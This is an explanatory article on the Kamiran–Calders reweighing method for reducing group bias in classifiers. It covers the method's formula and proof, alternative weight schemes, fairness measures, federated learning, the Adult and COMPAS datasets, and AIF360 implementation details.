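# Reweighing training data by group and label to reduce bias, in centralised and federated learning

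## Biased training data, measures of group bias and federated learning

Reweighing is a method for reducing bias in classifiers, which are machine-learning models that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases into classes. It gives each training example a weight that depends only on the person's group, such as men or women, and their label, such as hired or rejected. In the weighted data, group and label are statistically independent, so knowing someone's group no longer helps to guess their label. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the classifier on the weighted examples.

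Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy proposed reweighing in 2009. The standard reference is an extended paper by Kamiran and Calders, *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, published online in December 2011 and in print in 2012. It deals with one sensitive attribute (the feature that defines the groups) and one label, each with two values. The positive label is the outcome people want.

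Computing the weights requires knowing how many members of each group have each label. These counts are easy to get when all the records are in one table, but harder in federated learning, where organisations such as banks or hospitals train a model together without sharing their records.

### How a classifier picks up a gap between groups

Kamiran and Calders use a table of ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women got the job. The base rate, the share of a group's examples with the positive label, is therefore 80% for men and 40% for women, a gap of 40 percentage points.

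Training adjusts a classifier to match the recorded labels as closely as possible. If sex helps to predict the label, a rule that uses sex will match better. Accepting all ten applicants reproduces six of the ten past decisions, while accepting only the men reproduces seven. The algorithm favours the second rule because nothing in its training marks the extra match as unwelcome.

Whether it is unwelcome depends on how the gap got into the data, and the 2012 paper describes three situations. In one, an employment bureau wants to match candidates to jobs automatically and counts a past match as successful if the company hired the applicant. For senior posts, the companies had systematically favoured white men. The labels reflect the employers' preferences as well as the candidates' suitability, and only the suitability is worth learning.

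Training data can also be biased without discrimination in the everyday sense. For example, several researchers might survey hospital patients, each in a different region, and have to answer vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven ticks "anxious" more readily than the others, a model will learn that Eindhoven's patients are unusually anxious. Here the "sensitive attribute" is the source of the data. Removing its link with the label means assuming that the regional differences come from how the researchers labelled patients, not from the patients themselves.

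In the last case, a bank can hardly observe whether a borrower's family would help if the borrower lost their job, although this affects the risk of a mortgage. Where family support correlates with ethnicity, ethnicity becomes a proxy for it. The labels are correct and ethnicity makes the model more accurate, but the law forbids its use. The same conflict arose in car insurance. Men have more accidents, but in 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that from December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women less.

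A loss in accuracy is a real drawback for the bank. For the employment bureau, however, accuracy partly measures agreement with the biased decisions, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable in that case.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Removing the column for sex before training can fail to reduce bias. Three of the ten applicants applied for jobs in education; all three were women, and all three were unsuccessful. A rule that rejects applicants for education jobs and accepts everyone else reproduces nine of the ten decisions without using sex. It accepts all five men and two of the five women, so the gap between their acceptance rates grows from 40 percentage points to 60.

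Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect. The term comes from the United States, where colour-coded maps marked the areas in which a bank would not invest (Caton and Haas, 2020), so an address could serve as a proxy for race. Caton and Haas's survey, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, lists other proxies, including occupation and working hours for gender.

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect by training a decision tree on unaltered data, once with the sensitive attribute and once without it. The gaps below are differences in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points.

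| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91 | 17.92 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Census Income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| German Credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |

Deleting the column for sex helped most on the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, but half the gap remained. It did not help on Census Income, where the rise of 0.17 points is too small to mean much. That dataset also has a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model can still infer the sex of many people.

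One could delete the proxies too. In the paper's baseline test of this, removing the most closely correlated attributes one after another reduced accuracy along with the gap. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) explain in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that correlated features often carry much of the information the task needs. Deletion doesn't settle the legal question either, since Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984 also covers unfavourable treatment based on characteristics that generally go with a person's sex.

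### Four measures of group bias

Suppose a classifier screens 100 women and 100 men, and the recorded labels are available for comparison. The counts are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label, positive prediction | 28 | 48 |
| Positive label, negative prediction | 12 | 12 |
| Negative label, positive prediction | 6 | 12 |
| Negative label, negative prediction | 54 | 28 |

The classifier selects 34 women and 60 men. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier selects, which is 0.70 for women (28 of 40) and 0.80 for men (48 of 60). The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom it selects, which is 0.10 for women (6 of 60) and 0.30 for men (12 of 40).

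Four common measures are based on these rates. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), the paper on a widely used open-source toolkit, defines them by comparing the disadvantaged group with the favoured one, in that order.

| Measure | Definition | Here | Value without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Difference in rates of positive predictions | 0.34 − 0.60 = −0.26 | 0 |
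| Equal opportunity difference | Difference in true positive rates | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | Mean of the differences in true and false positive rates | (−0.10 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.15 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | Ratio of rates of positive predictions | 0.34 / 0.60 = 0.57 | 1 |

A negative difference means the disadvantaged group fares worse. Kamiran and Calders subtract in the opposite order, so their gaps are positive where the toolkit's are negative. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the order of subtraction.

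The measures can give different results for the same classifier. In the example, 40 women and 60 men have the positive label. A classifier that reproduced every label would have an equal opportunity difference and an average odds difference of zero, but a statistical parity difference of −0.20. Which result is right depends on whether the labels can be trusted. Statistical parity ignores the labels, which Le Quy and colleagues consider its main disadvantage. The two error-based measures assume the labels are correct, which is a poor assumption if they come from biased decisions. Reweighing removes the dependence between group and label from the training data, so it naturally targets statistical parity, and it has no step that equalises error rates.

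The average odds difference can also hide bias, because its two halves can cancel. If women's true positive rate were 10 points lower than men's and their false positive rate 10 points higher, the average would be zero, although the classifier would make both kinds of mistake more often for women. Le Quy and colleagues avoid this by adding the absolute differences, which would give 0.20 in this example.

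For the disparate impact ratio, the usual threshold is 0.8, according to *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods. The ratio becomes erratic when positive predictions are rare: selection rates of 1% and 2% give an alarming 0.5 with only one point between them. Abay, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning*, ran each of their experiments three times. In one of them the ratio averaged 0.84, comfortably above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The other three measures had standard deviations of about 0.2, which is steadier but hardly small. (One sentence in that paper swaps the definitions of the ratio and the statistical parity difference.)

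### Before, during or after training

Researchers classify methods for reducing bias by when they intervene. Pre-processing methods, such as reweighing, change the training data, in-processing methods change the learning algorithm, and post-processing methods change a trained model's predictions.

In-processing usually adds a penalty for unfairness to the loss function. Caton and Haas point out that only this approach can optimise a fairness measure directly while the model learns, but it requires being able to access and change the training procedure. Post-processing works even on a model whose internals are hidden, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group, but this requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. Kamiran and Calders find it contradictory to use the sensitive attribute to make decisions that are meant to be independent of it, and the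 practice may be hard to defend in law. Reweighing, by contrast, uses the attribute only during training.

Pre-processing leaves the choice of model open, but it does not directly control what the model does with the repaired data. The trained classifier can still show a gap between groups even if the training data has none.

Reweighing is one of the milder pre-processing methods. The same paper describes "massaging", which changes labels. For the ten applicants, it would change one rejected woman to accepted and one accepted man to rejected. Reweighing leaves every record unchanged and gives each cell (all examples that share a group and a label) a weight equal to the frequency it would have if group and label were independent, divided by its observed frequency. This gives more weight to accepted women and rejected men, and less to accepted men and rejected women.

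### Federated learning and heterogeneous clients

In federated learning, a server coordinates many data holders (the clients) as they train one model, and the raw records never leave the clients. Abay and colleagues give the example of a European bank whose branches cannot legally send customer data to a central place.

The basic algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016. In each round, the server sends the current model to some or all of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and returns the updated parameters. The server then averages the parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples, and uses the result as the model for the next round. If one client with 4,000 examples returns 0.5 for a parameter and another with 1,000 examples returns 1.0, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6.

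This exchange does not give the server the number of women or men in a client's data, or their labels. Each client has only its own counts, so the totals are unknown. Reweighing can therefore use local weights, which each client computes from its own counts, or global weights, which require clients to reveal some information about their counts.

The choice matters mainly because clients are often heterogeneous, meaning that their data differ in distribution, for example in group shares or base rates. In another of Abay and colleagues' examples, a bank branch near a women's college will have mostly female customers. A client with only one group cannot measure a gap between groups.

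Combined data can also show a gap that is absent from each separate dataset. Suppose one branch has 80 men and 20 women and approves 70% of each group, while another has 20 men and 80 women and approves 30% of each. Neither branch would find a gap in its own records, but together they approve 62 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, a gap of 24 points.

The training procedure can also add bias. FedAvg gives more influence to large clients, and therefore to the groups those clients mostly serve. When the clients are mobile phones, the server may select only phones that are charging, and which phones are charging can depend on whether their owners work day or night shifts. Abay and colleagues' experiments cover the other common setting, where the clients are a small number of companies or branches.

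### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Much of the evidence about reweighing comes from two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021, and found that 118 used Adult and 81 used COMPAS. Researchers still use both regularly, for instance in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on privacy-protected synthetic data.

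The Adult dataset, which Kamiran and Calders call Census Income, contains 48,842 records from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About two thirds of the people are men, and the share earning more than $50,000 is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women.

The main weakness of the Adult dataset is its income threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the original survey data and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall and the 89th for women. Because so few women earned more than that, predicting "low income" for a woman is nearly always right, and a standard model is more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%). They then varied the threshold and tested three fairness methods, which did not include reweighing. Equalising the groups' selection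 rates reduced accuracy considerably more when the threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near $50,000. A small loss of accuracy on Adult may therefore be partly due to the choice of threshold.

The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset to audit a commercial risk-assessment tool of the same name. The dataset covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years, so the favourable outcome is a prediction of no new arrest.

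The COMPAS labels record new arrests rather than new offences. Fabris and colleagues stress that the labels partly reflect where and whom the police arrest, so a classifier with equal true positive rates on COMPAS may be fair only with respect to the arrest records. The dataset also contains a processing error, because ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that this raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error is relevant to reweighing because the method computes its weights from such rates.

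The evidence suggests that methods behave differently on different datasets, so results on only two count for less. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, compared seven fairness methods, again without reweighing, on 44 datasets. The ranking of the methods changed considerably between datasets, and many of the interventions changed the scores by no more than 0.01. How well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute, the condition behind redlining, helped to explain the results for all seven methods.

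## Computing the weights from a table of counts

### The procedure

Let N be the number of training examples, N(s) the number in group s, N(y) the number with label y, and N(s,y) the number in the cell for group s and label y.

1. Count the examples in each cell and add up the totals for each group and each label.
2. For each cell, compute the Kamiran–Calders weight W(s,y) = N(s) × N(y) / (N × N(s,y)).
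3. Give every example the weight of its cell.

The weight for each cell is its expected count under independence, N(s) × N(y) / N, divided by its observed count. It is above 1 for cells with fewer examples than expected and below 1 for cells with more.

Five of the ten job applicants are women and six of the ten were accepted, so the expected number of accepted women is 5 × 6 / 10 = 3. The actual number is 2, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 3 / 2 = 1.5.

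| Cell | Count | Expected count | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Accepted women now have 3 of the women's 5 units of weight, and accepted men have 3 of the men's 5. Both weighted base rates are 60%, so the gap has fallen from 40 percentage points to zero.

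The weights should come from the training data only. Kamiran and Calders used cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into training and test parts. Each time, they applied reweighing to the training part and left the test records unchanged.

Equivalently, each weight is the label's overall share divided by its share within the group. For accepted women this is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.preprocessing.reweighing*, part of an open-source library, computes the weights this way.

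### Why the dependence disappears

Kamiran and Calders call it easy to see that the weighted data are unbiased, and give no proof. The proof is short. A cell contains N(s,y) examples, each with weight W(s,y), so its total weight is

N(s,y) × N(s) × N(y) / (N × N(s,y)) = N(s) × N(y) / N.

Adding up the weighted counts N(s) × N(y) / N over the labels gives N(s), because the N(y) add up to N, so each group keeps its original size. Adding them up over the groups gives N(y), so the overall positive rate also stays the same. Within group s, the weighted share of label y is its weighted count divided by N(s), which is N(y) / N. This share doesn't depend on s, so every group has the same base rate, and group and label are independent in the weighted data.

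The proof covers only these two variables. It does not make the label independent of occupation or of any other proxy for the group.

Dividing a group's weight for acceptance by its weight for rejection gives the factor by which reweighing changes the group's odds of acceptance. Among the ten applicants, the odds for women rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25. For men they fall from 4:1 to 3:2, a factor of 0.75 / 2 = 0.375. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) applies this to logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds from a weighted sum of the features. If the features include group membership, reweighing is equivalent to adding the logarithm of a group's factor to the predicted log-odds of everyone in that group, about +0.81 for the women here and −0.98 for the men.

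Reweighing usually has to change the smaller group's positive rate more, because the larger group has more influence on the overall rate. Suppose a company accepted 450 of 900 men and 30 of 100 women. The overall rate is 48%, close to the men's 50%. The weights are 0.96 for accepted men and 1.04 for rejected men, but 1.6 for accepted women and 0.74 for rejected women. In the experiments of *Reweighting is not Harmless*, the log-odds of the group with the higher base rate shifted by −0.07 when it was the majority and by −0.26 when it was the minority.

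### Balanced weights

Some papers use the same name for a different formula, the balanced weight. With two groups and two labels, this is N / (4 × N(s,y)), which gives each of the four cells a quarter of the total weight.

| Cell | Kamiran–Calders weight | Balanced weight | Total balanced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Women, rejected | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| Men, accepted | 0.75 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
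| Men, rejected | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Balanced weights also close the gap, but they move the positive rate from 60% to 50% for both sexes. They also make the groups equal in size, which has no effect here because there were already five men and five women. In the company with 900 men and 100 women, they would raise the women's share of the total weight from 10% to 50%.

*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) compares both formulas with a third, N(s) / N(s,y), which keeps the groups' relative sizes but sets the positive rate to 50%. The paper calls the third method FairBalance and the balanced weights FairBalanceVariant.

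| Weights | Base rate in every group | Relative group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiran–Calders | The original overall rate | Unchanged |
| FairBalance | 50% | Unchanged |
| Balanced | 50% | Equal |

The change in the positive rate matters when the number of positive decisions is limited. Kamiran and Calders assume that the classifier should select about the same share of people as were selected in the training data, because a bank can grant only so many loans and a university can admit only so many students. A model trained on data with too high a positive rate will tend to select too many people, unless someone adjusts its cut-off score afterwards. Its predicted probabilities will also be too high to use as estimates of, for example, the risk of default.

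The choice matters more the further the original positive rate is from 50%. In the Adult dataset the rate is about 24%, so balanced weights roughly double it. Yu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 30 random splits of the data. On Adult, the median accuracy was 0.84 with Kamiran–Calders weights and 0.81 with balanced weights. On COMPAS, where the positive rate is already about 55%, the figures were 0.67 and 0.66.

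There is also an argument for a positive rate of 50%. In a logistic regression that can fit each group separately, the weighted errors within each group sum to zero. If positive and negative labels have equal total weight in each group, the average prediction for people with a positive label and the average for people with a negative label therefore add up to 1. These averages are smoothed versions of the true and false positive rates. Because their sum is the same in every group, the smoothed average odds difference on the training data is zero.

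Kamiran–Calders weights give this guarantee only if the overall positive rate is 50%. On Adult's test data, the average odds difference (here the largest between any two combinations of sex and race) was 0.08 with these weights, 0.05 with balanced weights and 0.03 with FairBalance. The guarantee is limited because the measure averages the differences in true and false positive rates, which can cancel. Yu and colleagues found remaining differences in true positive rates, even on the training data.

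Balanced weights therefore suit someone who trusts the labels and cares about error rates, while Kamiran–Calders weights suit someone who wants equal selection rates at the existing overall level. The word "reweighing" does not show which method a paper used. *PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022), which presents a privacy-preserving method for federated learning, uses the word for balanced weights and cites Kamiran and Calders for another version. Readers can identify balanced weights from the formula, where N(s,y) is the only count that differs from cell to cell.

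### Multiplying all weights by a constant

Some papers put the same weights on a different scale. Yu and colleagues leave N out of the Kamiran–Calders formula, so the ten applicants get weights of 15, 6.67, 7.5 and 20. These are ten times the earlier weights, but their ratios are the same, so an accepted woman still counts twice as much as an accepted man.

A weighted base rate is one sum of weights divided by another, so multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change it. With the larger weights, women's base rate is (2 × 15) / (2 × 15 + 3 × 6.67), which is again 60%. The balanced weights in *PrivFairFL* and *FairBalance*, N / (4 × N(s,y)) and 1 / N(s,y) respectively, also differ only by a constant factor.

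The scale of the weights affects some training procedures. If a model's loss function includes a fixed penalty for complexity, multiplying all the weights by ten makes the penalty count for a tenth as much. Scaling the weights to add up to N avoids this problem when comparing weighted and unweighted training.

### More than two groups

The proof doesn't depend on there being two groups, so the same formula works for an attribute with five values. For balanced weights, the 4 becomes the total number of cells.

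Kamiran and Calders reduce an attribute with more than two values to two, the disadvantaged group and everyone else. This keeps the count in each cell large, but reweighing then equalises only the base rates of those two groups. If "everyone else" consists of three ethnic groups with different base rates, those differences remain.

With several sensitive attributes, one has to decide whether to treat them separately or cross them, so that, for example, Black women form one group and white women another. Separate treatment can miss a large gap. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, with these base rates:

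| | Ethnicity A | Ethnicity B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 80% |
| Men | 80% | 20% |

Women and men both have a base rate of 50%, and so do the two ethnicities. Reweighing by sex alone or by ethnicity alone therefore gives everyone a weight of 1 and leaves gaps of 60 points between some of the four groups defined by sex and ethnicity together. Reweighing by both attributes together gives all four groups a base rate of 50%. It also guarantees that the label is independent of each attribute on its own, because merging groups with equal base rates doesn't change the rate.

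Defining groups by several attributes at once makes the cells smaller. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluates models that predict deaths among hospital patients. Crossing ethnicity, gender and insurance produced 30 groups of between 9 and 817 patients. Deaths per group ranged from 1 to 101, with a median of 5. Weights based on such counts would depend heavily on a few patients.

### Empty cells and tiny cells

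If a cell is empty, its weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. For example, if the one rejected man among the ten applicants had been accepted, all five men would have a positive label. No weights could then lower the men's base rate below 100%, because there would be no rejected man to receive more weight.

The formula still produces weights for the other three cells: 1.75 for accepted women, 0.5 for rejected women and 0.7 for accepted men. These weights raise the women's base rate from 40% to 70%, but the men's remains 100%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 30 instead of disappearing, and the weights add up to 8.5 instead of 10. Adding a small number to every count avoids the division by zero, but the data still contains no rejected men. The remedies are to collect more data, merge groups or use another method.

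A cell with very few examples has a defined weight, but the weight may be very large. Suppose 499 of 900 men and only 1 of 100 women have a positive label. The overall positive rate is 50%, so the expected number of women with a positive label is 50, and the one such woman gets a weight of 50. She counts as much as the other 99 women together. The model may then learn to predict a positive label for other women who share incidental details with her, such as her town or an unusual job. If her label was recorded wrongly, that error also gets a weight of 50.

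Small counts also make the weights unstable. Among the ten applicants, the one rejected man has a weight of 2. If one of the accepted men had also been rejected, each rejected man would have a weight of 1.25.

Capping the largest weights limits the influence of individual records, but it brings back part of the gap in base rates. With a cap of 10, the 100 women would have a weighted base rate of 10 / 60, or about 17%, compared with 50% for the men.

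*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) tries another remedy with a different fairness method, duplicating training records until every combination of age, gender and ethnicity has at least 30 records. This made the predicted rates more even across ages for most groups. Duplicating records adds no new information, however, and cannot fill an empty cell.

### Effective sample size

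Unequal weights make estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. *balance* (2023), the paper on a Python package for weighting survey data, describes it as approximately the number of independent observations that would give the same variance as the weighted sample. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of examples. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change it.

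For the ten applicants, the Kamiran–Calders weights add up to 10 and their squares add up to 12.08, so the effective sample size is 10² / 12.08, or about 8.3. With balanced weights it is about 7.7.

The difference between the two methods is much larger when the groups differ in size. In the company with 900 men and 100 women, the effective sample size is 983 with Kamiran–Calders weights and 307 with balanced weights. Most of the loss with balanced weights comes from giving the 100 women as much total weight as the 900 men.

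A problem in one group may not show in a single figure for the whole dataset. Two papers on statistical methods, *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) and *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026), also calculate the figure within each group. For the company's Kamiran–Calders weights, it is 899 for the 900 men but 87 for the 100 women. In the example with only one positive label among 100 women, it is about 4 for the women, a clear warning that their weighted data depend on very few people.

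The effective sample size is only a rough guide for reweighing. Its formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, according to *balance*, but reweighing calculates the weights from the outcome. The effective sample size is useful for spotting extreme weights and comparing weighting schemes, but not for calculating confidence intervals.

### The AIF360 implementation

The AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) toolkit offers reweighing in two forms. The original class requires the user to specify the privileged and unprivileged groups and to supply the data as a `BinaryLabelDataset`, the toolkit's own format for data with binary labels. Its `fit` method computes the four weights, and its `transform` method returns a copy of the dataset with only the `instance_weights` changed.

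If the data already have weights, for instance from a survey, AIF360 adds up these weights instead of counting records, then multiplies each old weight by the new factor. The result is correct for the population that the survey represents. Holistic AI's code also accepts existing weights, but it counts every record as 1 and replaces the old weights.

Because `transform` multiplies the existing weights, calling it again on its own output without a new `fit` applies the factors twice by mistake, which squares them. For the ten applicants, the weighted base rate would become 77% for women and 36% for men, a gap of 41 points in the opposite direction. Calling `fit` again first prevents this, because group and label are already independent in the weighted data and all the new factors are 1.

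The original class doesn't check for empty cells. Dividing by a zero count gives infinity and a warning from the numerical library, but no record receives the infinite weight. The program still returns data, with part of the gap remaining. Records that belong to neither of the specified groups keep their old weights but still count towards the overall positive rate. Reweighing moves the two specified groups to that rate and leaves the rate of any third group unchanged.

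The second form works with scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. According to AIF360's documentation, this form's `fit_transform` method returns the unchanged samples and a separate list of weights. This breaks scikit-learn's conventions, so a pipeline, which chains processing steps, needs the wrapper `ReweighingMeta` to pass the weights to the learning algorithm. The table `reweigh_factors_` lists the factor for each combination of group and label, which makes extreme values easy to see.

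This version crosses all the sensitive attributes that the user names. If the user names none, it crosses every attribute that the dataset marks as protected, so the user can end up with many small cells without choosing to.

In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of several fairness toolkits. For AIF360's reweighing, they could not find which definition of fairness it targets, whether it guarantees anything, or how it handles several attributes. The page for the scikit-learn version does explain how it handles several attributes.

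Users can check the result by adding up the returned weights in each cell. Every group should have the same weighted base rate, equal to the overall rate before reweighing, and the total weight should be unchanged. This check detects empty cells, weights applied twice and groups left out by mistake.

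## Training a classifier on the weighted data

### How weights enter a learning algorithm

Most learning algorithms choose a model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Without weights, the algorithm minimises the sum of the losses over all examples. With weights, it first multiplies each example's loss by the example's weight:

total loss = Σ w × loss(prediction, label)

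Suppose a model gives each of the ten job applicants a 50% chance of acceptance. The usual logarithmic loss is then 0.69 for every example. With Kamiran–Calders weights, the loss is 0.52 for an accepted man, 1.04 for an accepted woman and 1.39 for the one rejected man, so the algorithm can reduce the total loss most by improving its prediction for the rejected man. Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as a form of cost-sensitive learning, in which some mistakes count more than others. In software, the user usually passes the weights to the training function as "sample weights".

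Naive Bayes and decision trees work with counts, and a weight can make a record count as more or less than one. Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature value is among positive and among negative examples, then multiplies the ratios of these frequencies as if the features were independent. Two of the six accepted applicants are women, and so are three of the four rejected ones. Being a woman therefore multiplies the odds of acceptance by (2/6) / (3/4) = 0.44. In the weighted data, women make up half the total weight of each class, so the factor is 1 and sex no longer affects the prediction. Weighting also changes other factors, such as the one for healthcare jobs, which falls from 1.33 to 0.75, mainly because the rejected man, who has a weight of 2, applied for a healthcare job.

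A decision tree splits the records into subsets, called leaves, and predicts the most common label in each. With weighted records, it predicts the label with the largest total weight. If a tree splits the ten applicants by job type, the healthcare leaf contains an accepted man (0.75), an accepted woman (1.5) and the rejected man (2). The tree still predicts acceptance there, because the accepted applicants have a total weight of 2.25, against 2 for the rejected man. The weights cannot change the predictions in the other two leaves, because all four applicants for board jobs were accepted and all three for education jobs were rejected. The tree therefore rejects only the applicants for education jobs, with or without weights, and its predictions keep the gap of 60 percentage points although the weighted data has no gap.

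Weights have no effect at all on a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training record.

### Uniform sampling, preferential sampling and massaging

For algorithms that do not accept weights, Kamiran and Calders propose changing the number of records in each combination of group and label to the number expected if group and label were independent. The two accepted women, for example, become three.

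Uniform sampling draws these records at random from each cell, with replacement. The result varies from run to run, and even a cell that grows can lose one of its original records. For example, three draws from the two accepted women leave one of them out a quarter of the time.

Preferential sampling first trains a ranker, a model that scores each record by its estimated probability of a positive label. It then duplicates or removes the records closest to the decision boundary, on the assumption that discrimination is most likely to have affected borderline cases. The table uses the scores that Kamiran and Calders obtained from naive Bayes.

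| Cell | Before | After | Change under preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 3 | Duplicate the woman with a score of 76% |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | Remove the woman with a score of 40% |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 3 | Remove the man with a score of 69% |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | Duplicate the man with a score of 30% |

The last sampling step in the paper's pseudocode mistakenly subtracts the disadvantaged group's rounded weight instead of the favoured group's, so it adds too many records to the favoured group's negative cell.

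The third alternative, massaging, uses the same kind of ranker to change labels. It relabels the rejected members of the disadvantaged group with the highest scores as accepted, and equally many accepted members of the favoured group with the lowest scores as rejected. The number of pairs is

M = gap × (size of group 1) × (size of group 2) / N.

For the ten applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, so the woman with a score of 40% becomes "accepted" and the man with a score of 69% becomes "rejected". For the company that accepted 450 of 900 men and 30 of 100 women, M = 0.2 × 900 × 100 / 1,000 = 18. Changing 18 labels in each group gives both groups a base rate of 48%. If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a very small gap in the other direction.

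Massaging closes the gap with the fewest label changes possible while keeping the overall positive rate the same. But the resulting table contains decisions that nobody made, which may be hard to explain to an auditor. Both massaging and preferential sampling depend on a ranker trained on the biased data. If that ranker gives low scores to applicants for education jobs, the women who applied for them will be the last to benefit. Reweighing and uniform sampling need no ranker, but they reduced the gap less in the paper's tests.

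### Weighting or resampling

Weighting and resampling have the same expected loss, but they can behave differently during training. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, updates the model after each example or small batch. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) analyses a model with a single parameter. One group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so its examples have a weight of 6. With weighting, the algorithm rarely draws an example from this group, and takes a step six times the normal size when it does. These large steps can move the model away from the best solution.

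Their stability conditions imply that the learning rate, which sets the step size, can be as high as 2 with resampling but only 0.33 with weighting before this happens. Resampling here means drawing a new example at every step with the corrected probabilities, so no record is permanently discarded.

Kamiran–Calders weights are usually smaller than 6. On the Adult dataset, the largest is about 2.2, for women with high incomes. The problem is more serious for tiny cells, such as the one in the earlier example that contains just one woman, with a weight of 50.

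Resampling has its own drawback if it discards data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) compares weighting with cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one, for models with nearly as many parameters as examples. In its theoretical results, both methods equalised the error rates of the two classes, but weighting had much lower errors.

### Rules for training and testing

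Weights should be computed from the training data only, and the same rule applies to resampling, massaging and the ranker. Resampling before the split is especially bad because copies of the same person's record can end up in both the training and the test data, which inflates the test results.

The test data should stay unaltered because the model will be used on real applicants, whose base rates differ between groups. Weighted test data represent a population in which the two groups have equal base rates. Testing on massaged data would count predictions as correct when they match the altered labels. When cells are small, it helps to split the data so that each cell makes up the same share of the training and test sets, as *Reweighting is not Harmless* did.

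Tuning can undo the effect of the weights. If someone tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on biased labels, the choice favours models that reproduce the bias. Kamiran and Calders avoided this by using default settings. Anyone who does tune should choose settings by both accuracy and the gap between groups, measured on unaltered validation data.

One also has to decide whether the model may see the sensitive attribute. There are three options:

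- The attribute is a feature during both training and prediction.
- It is a feature during training, but the model does not receive it at prediction.
- It is never a feature and serves only to compute the weights.

Kamiran and Calders tested the first two options and got very similar results on Adult. They prefer the second because they object to using the attribute in decisions. That option requires an algorithm that can handle a missing value, so the third is simpler in practice.

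### What the weights do to the learning target

The choice matters because a model that takes the group as an input learns odds of a positive label that reweighing has multiplied by a fixed factor for each group. Among people in group s who share the features x, reweighing multiplies the frequency of positive labels by W(s,1) and the frequency of negative labels by W(s,0), so it multiplies their odds of a positive label by W(s,1) / W(s,0).

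Each weight equals the label's overall share divided by its share within the group, or W(s,y) = P(y) / P(y|s). Substituting this gives

new odds = old odds × (overall odds) / (odds in group s).

The factor doesn't contain x, so it is the same for everyone in the group. In logarithms, the change is an addition:

shift for group s = logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1|s),

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A group with a base rate above the overall rate moves down, and a group below it moves up.

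In a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing only has to change the intercept and the group coefficient, while the coefficients for education, experience and other features stay the same. According to *Reweighting is not Harmless*, this requires a large sample, no penalty on the coefficients and a correctly specified model, meaning that the true log-odds are a linear function of the features. If the model is misspecified, the weights change which errors count most in the fit, so the other coefficients change too.

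The shift affects comparisons between groups but not the order of people within each group. Among the ten applicants, the factors were 2.25 for women and 0.375 for men. If a woman and a man both had an estimate of 50% before reweighing, hers would become 69% and his 27%.

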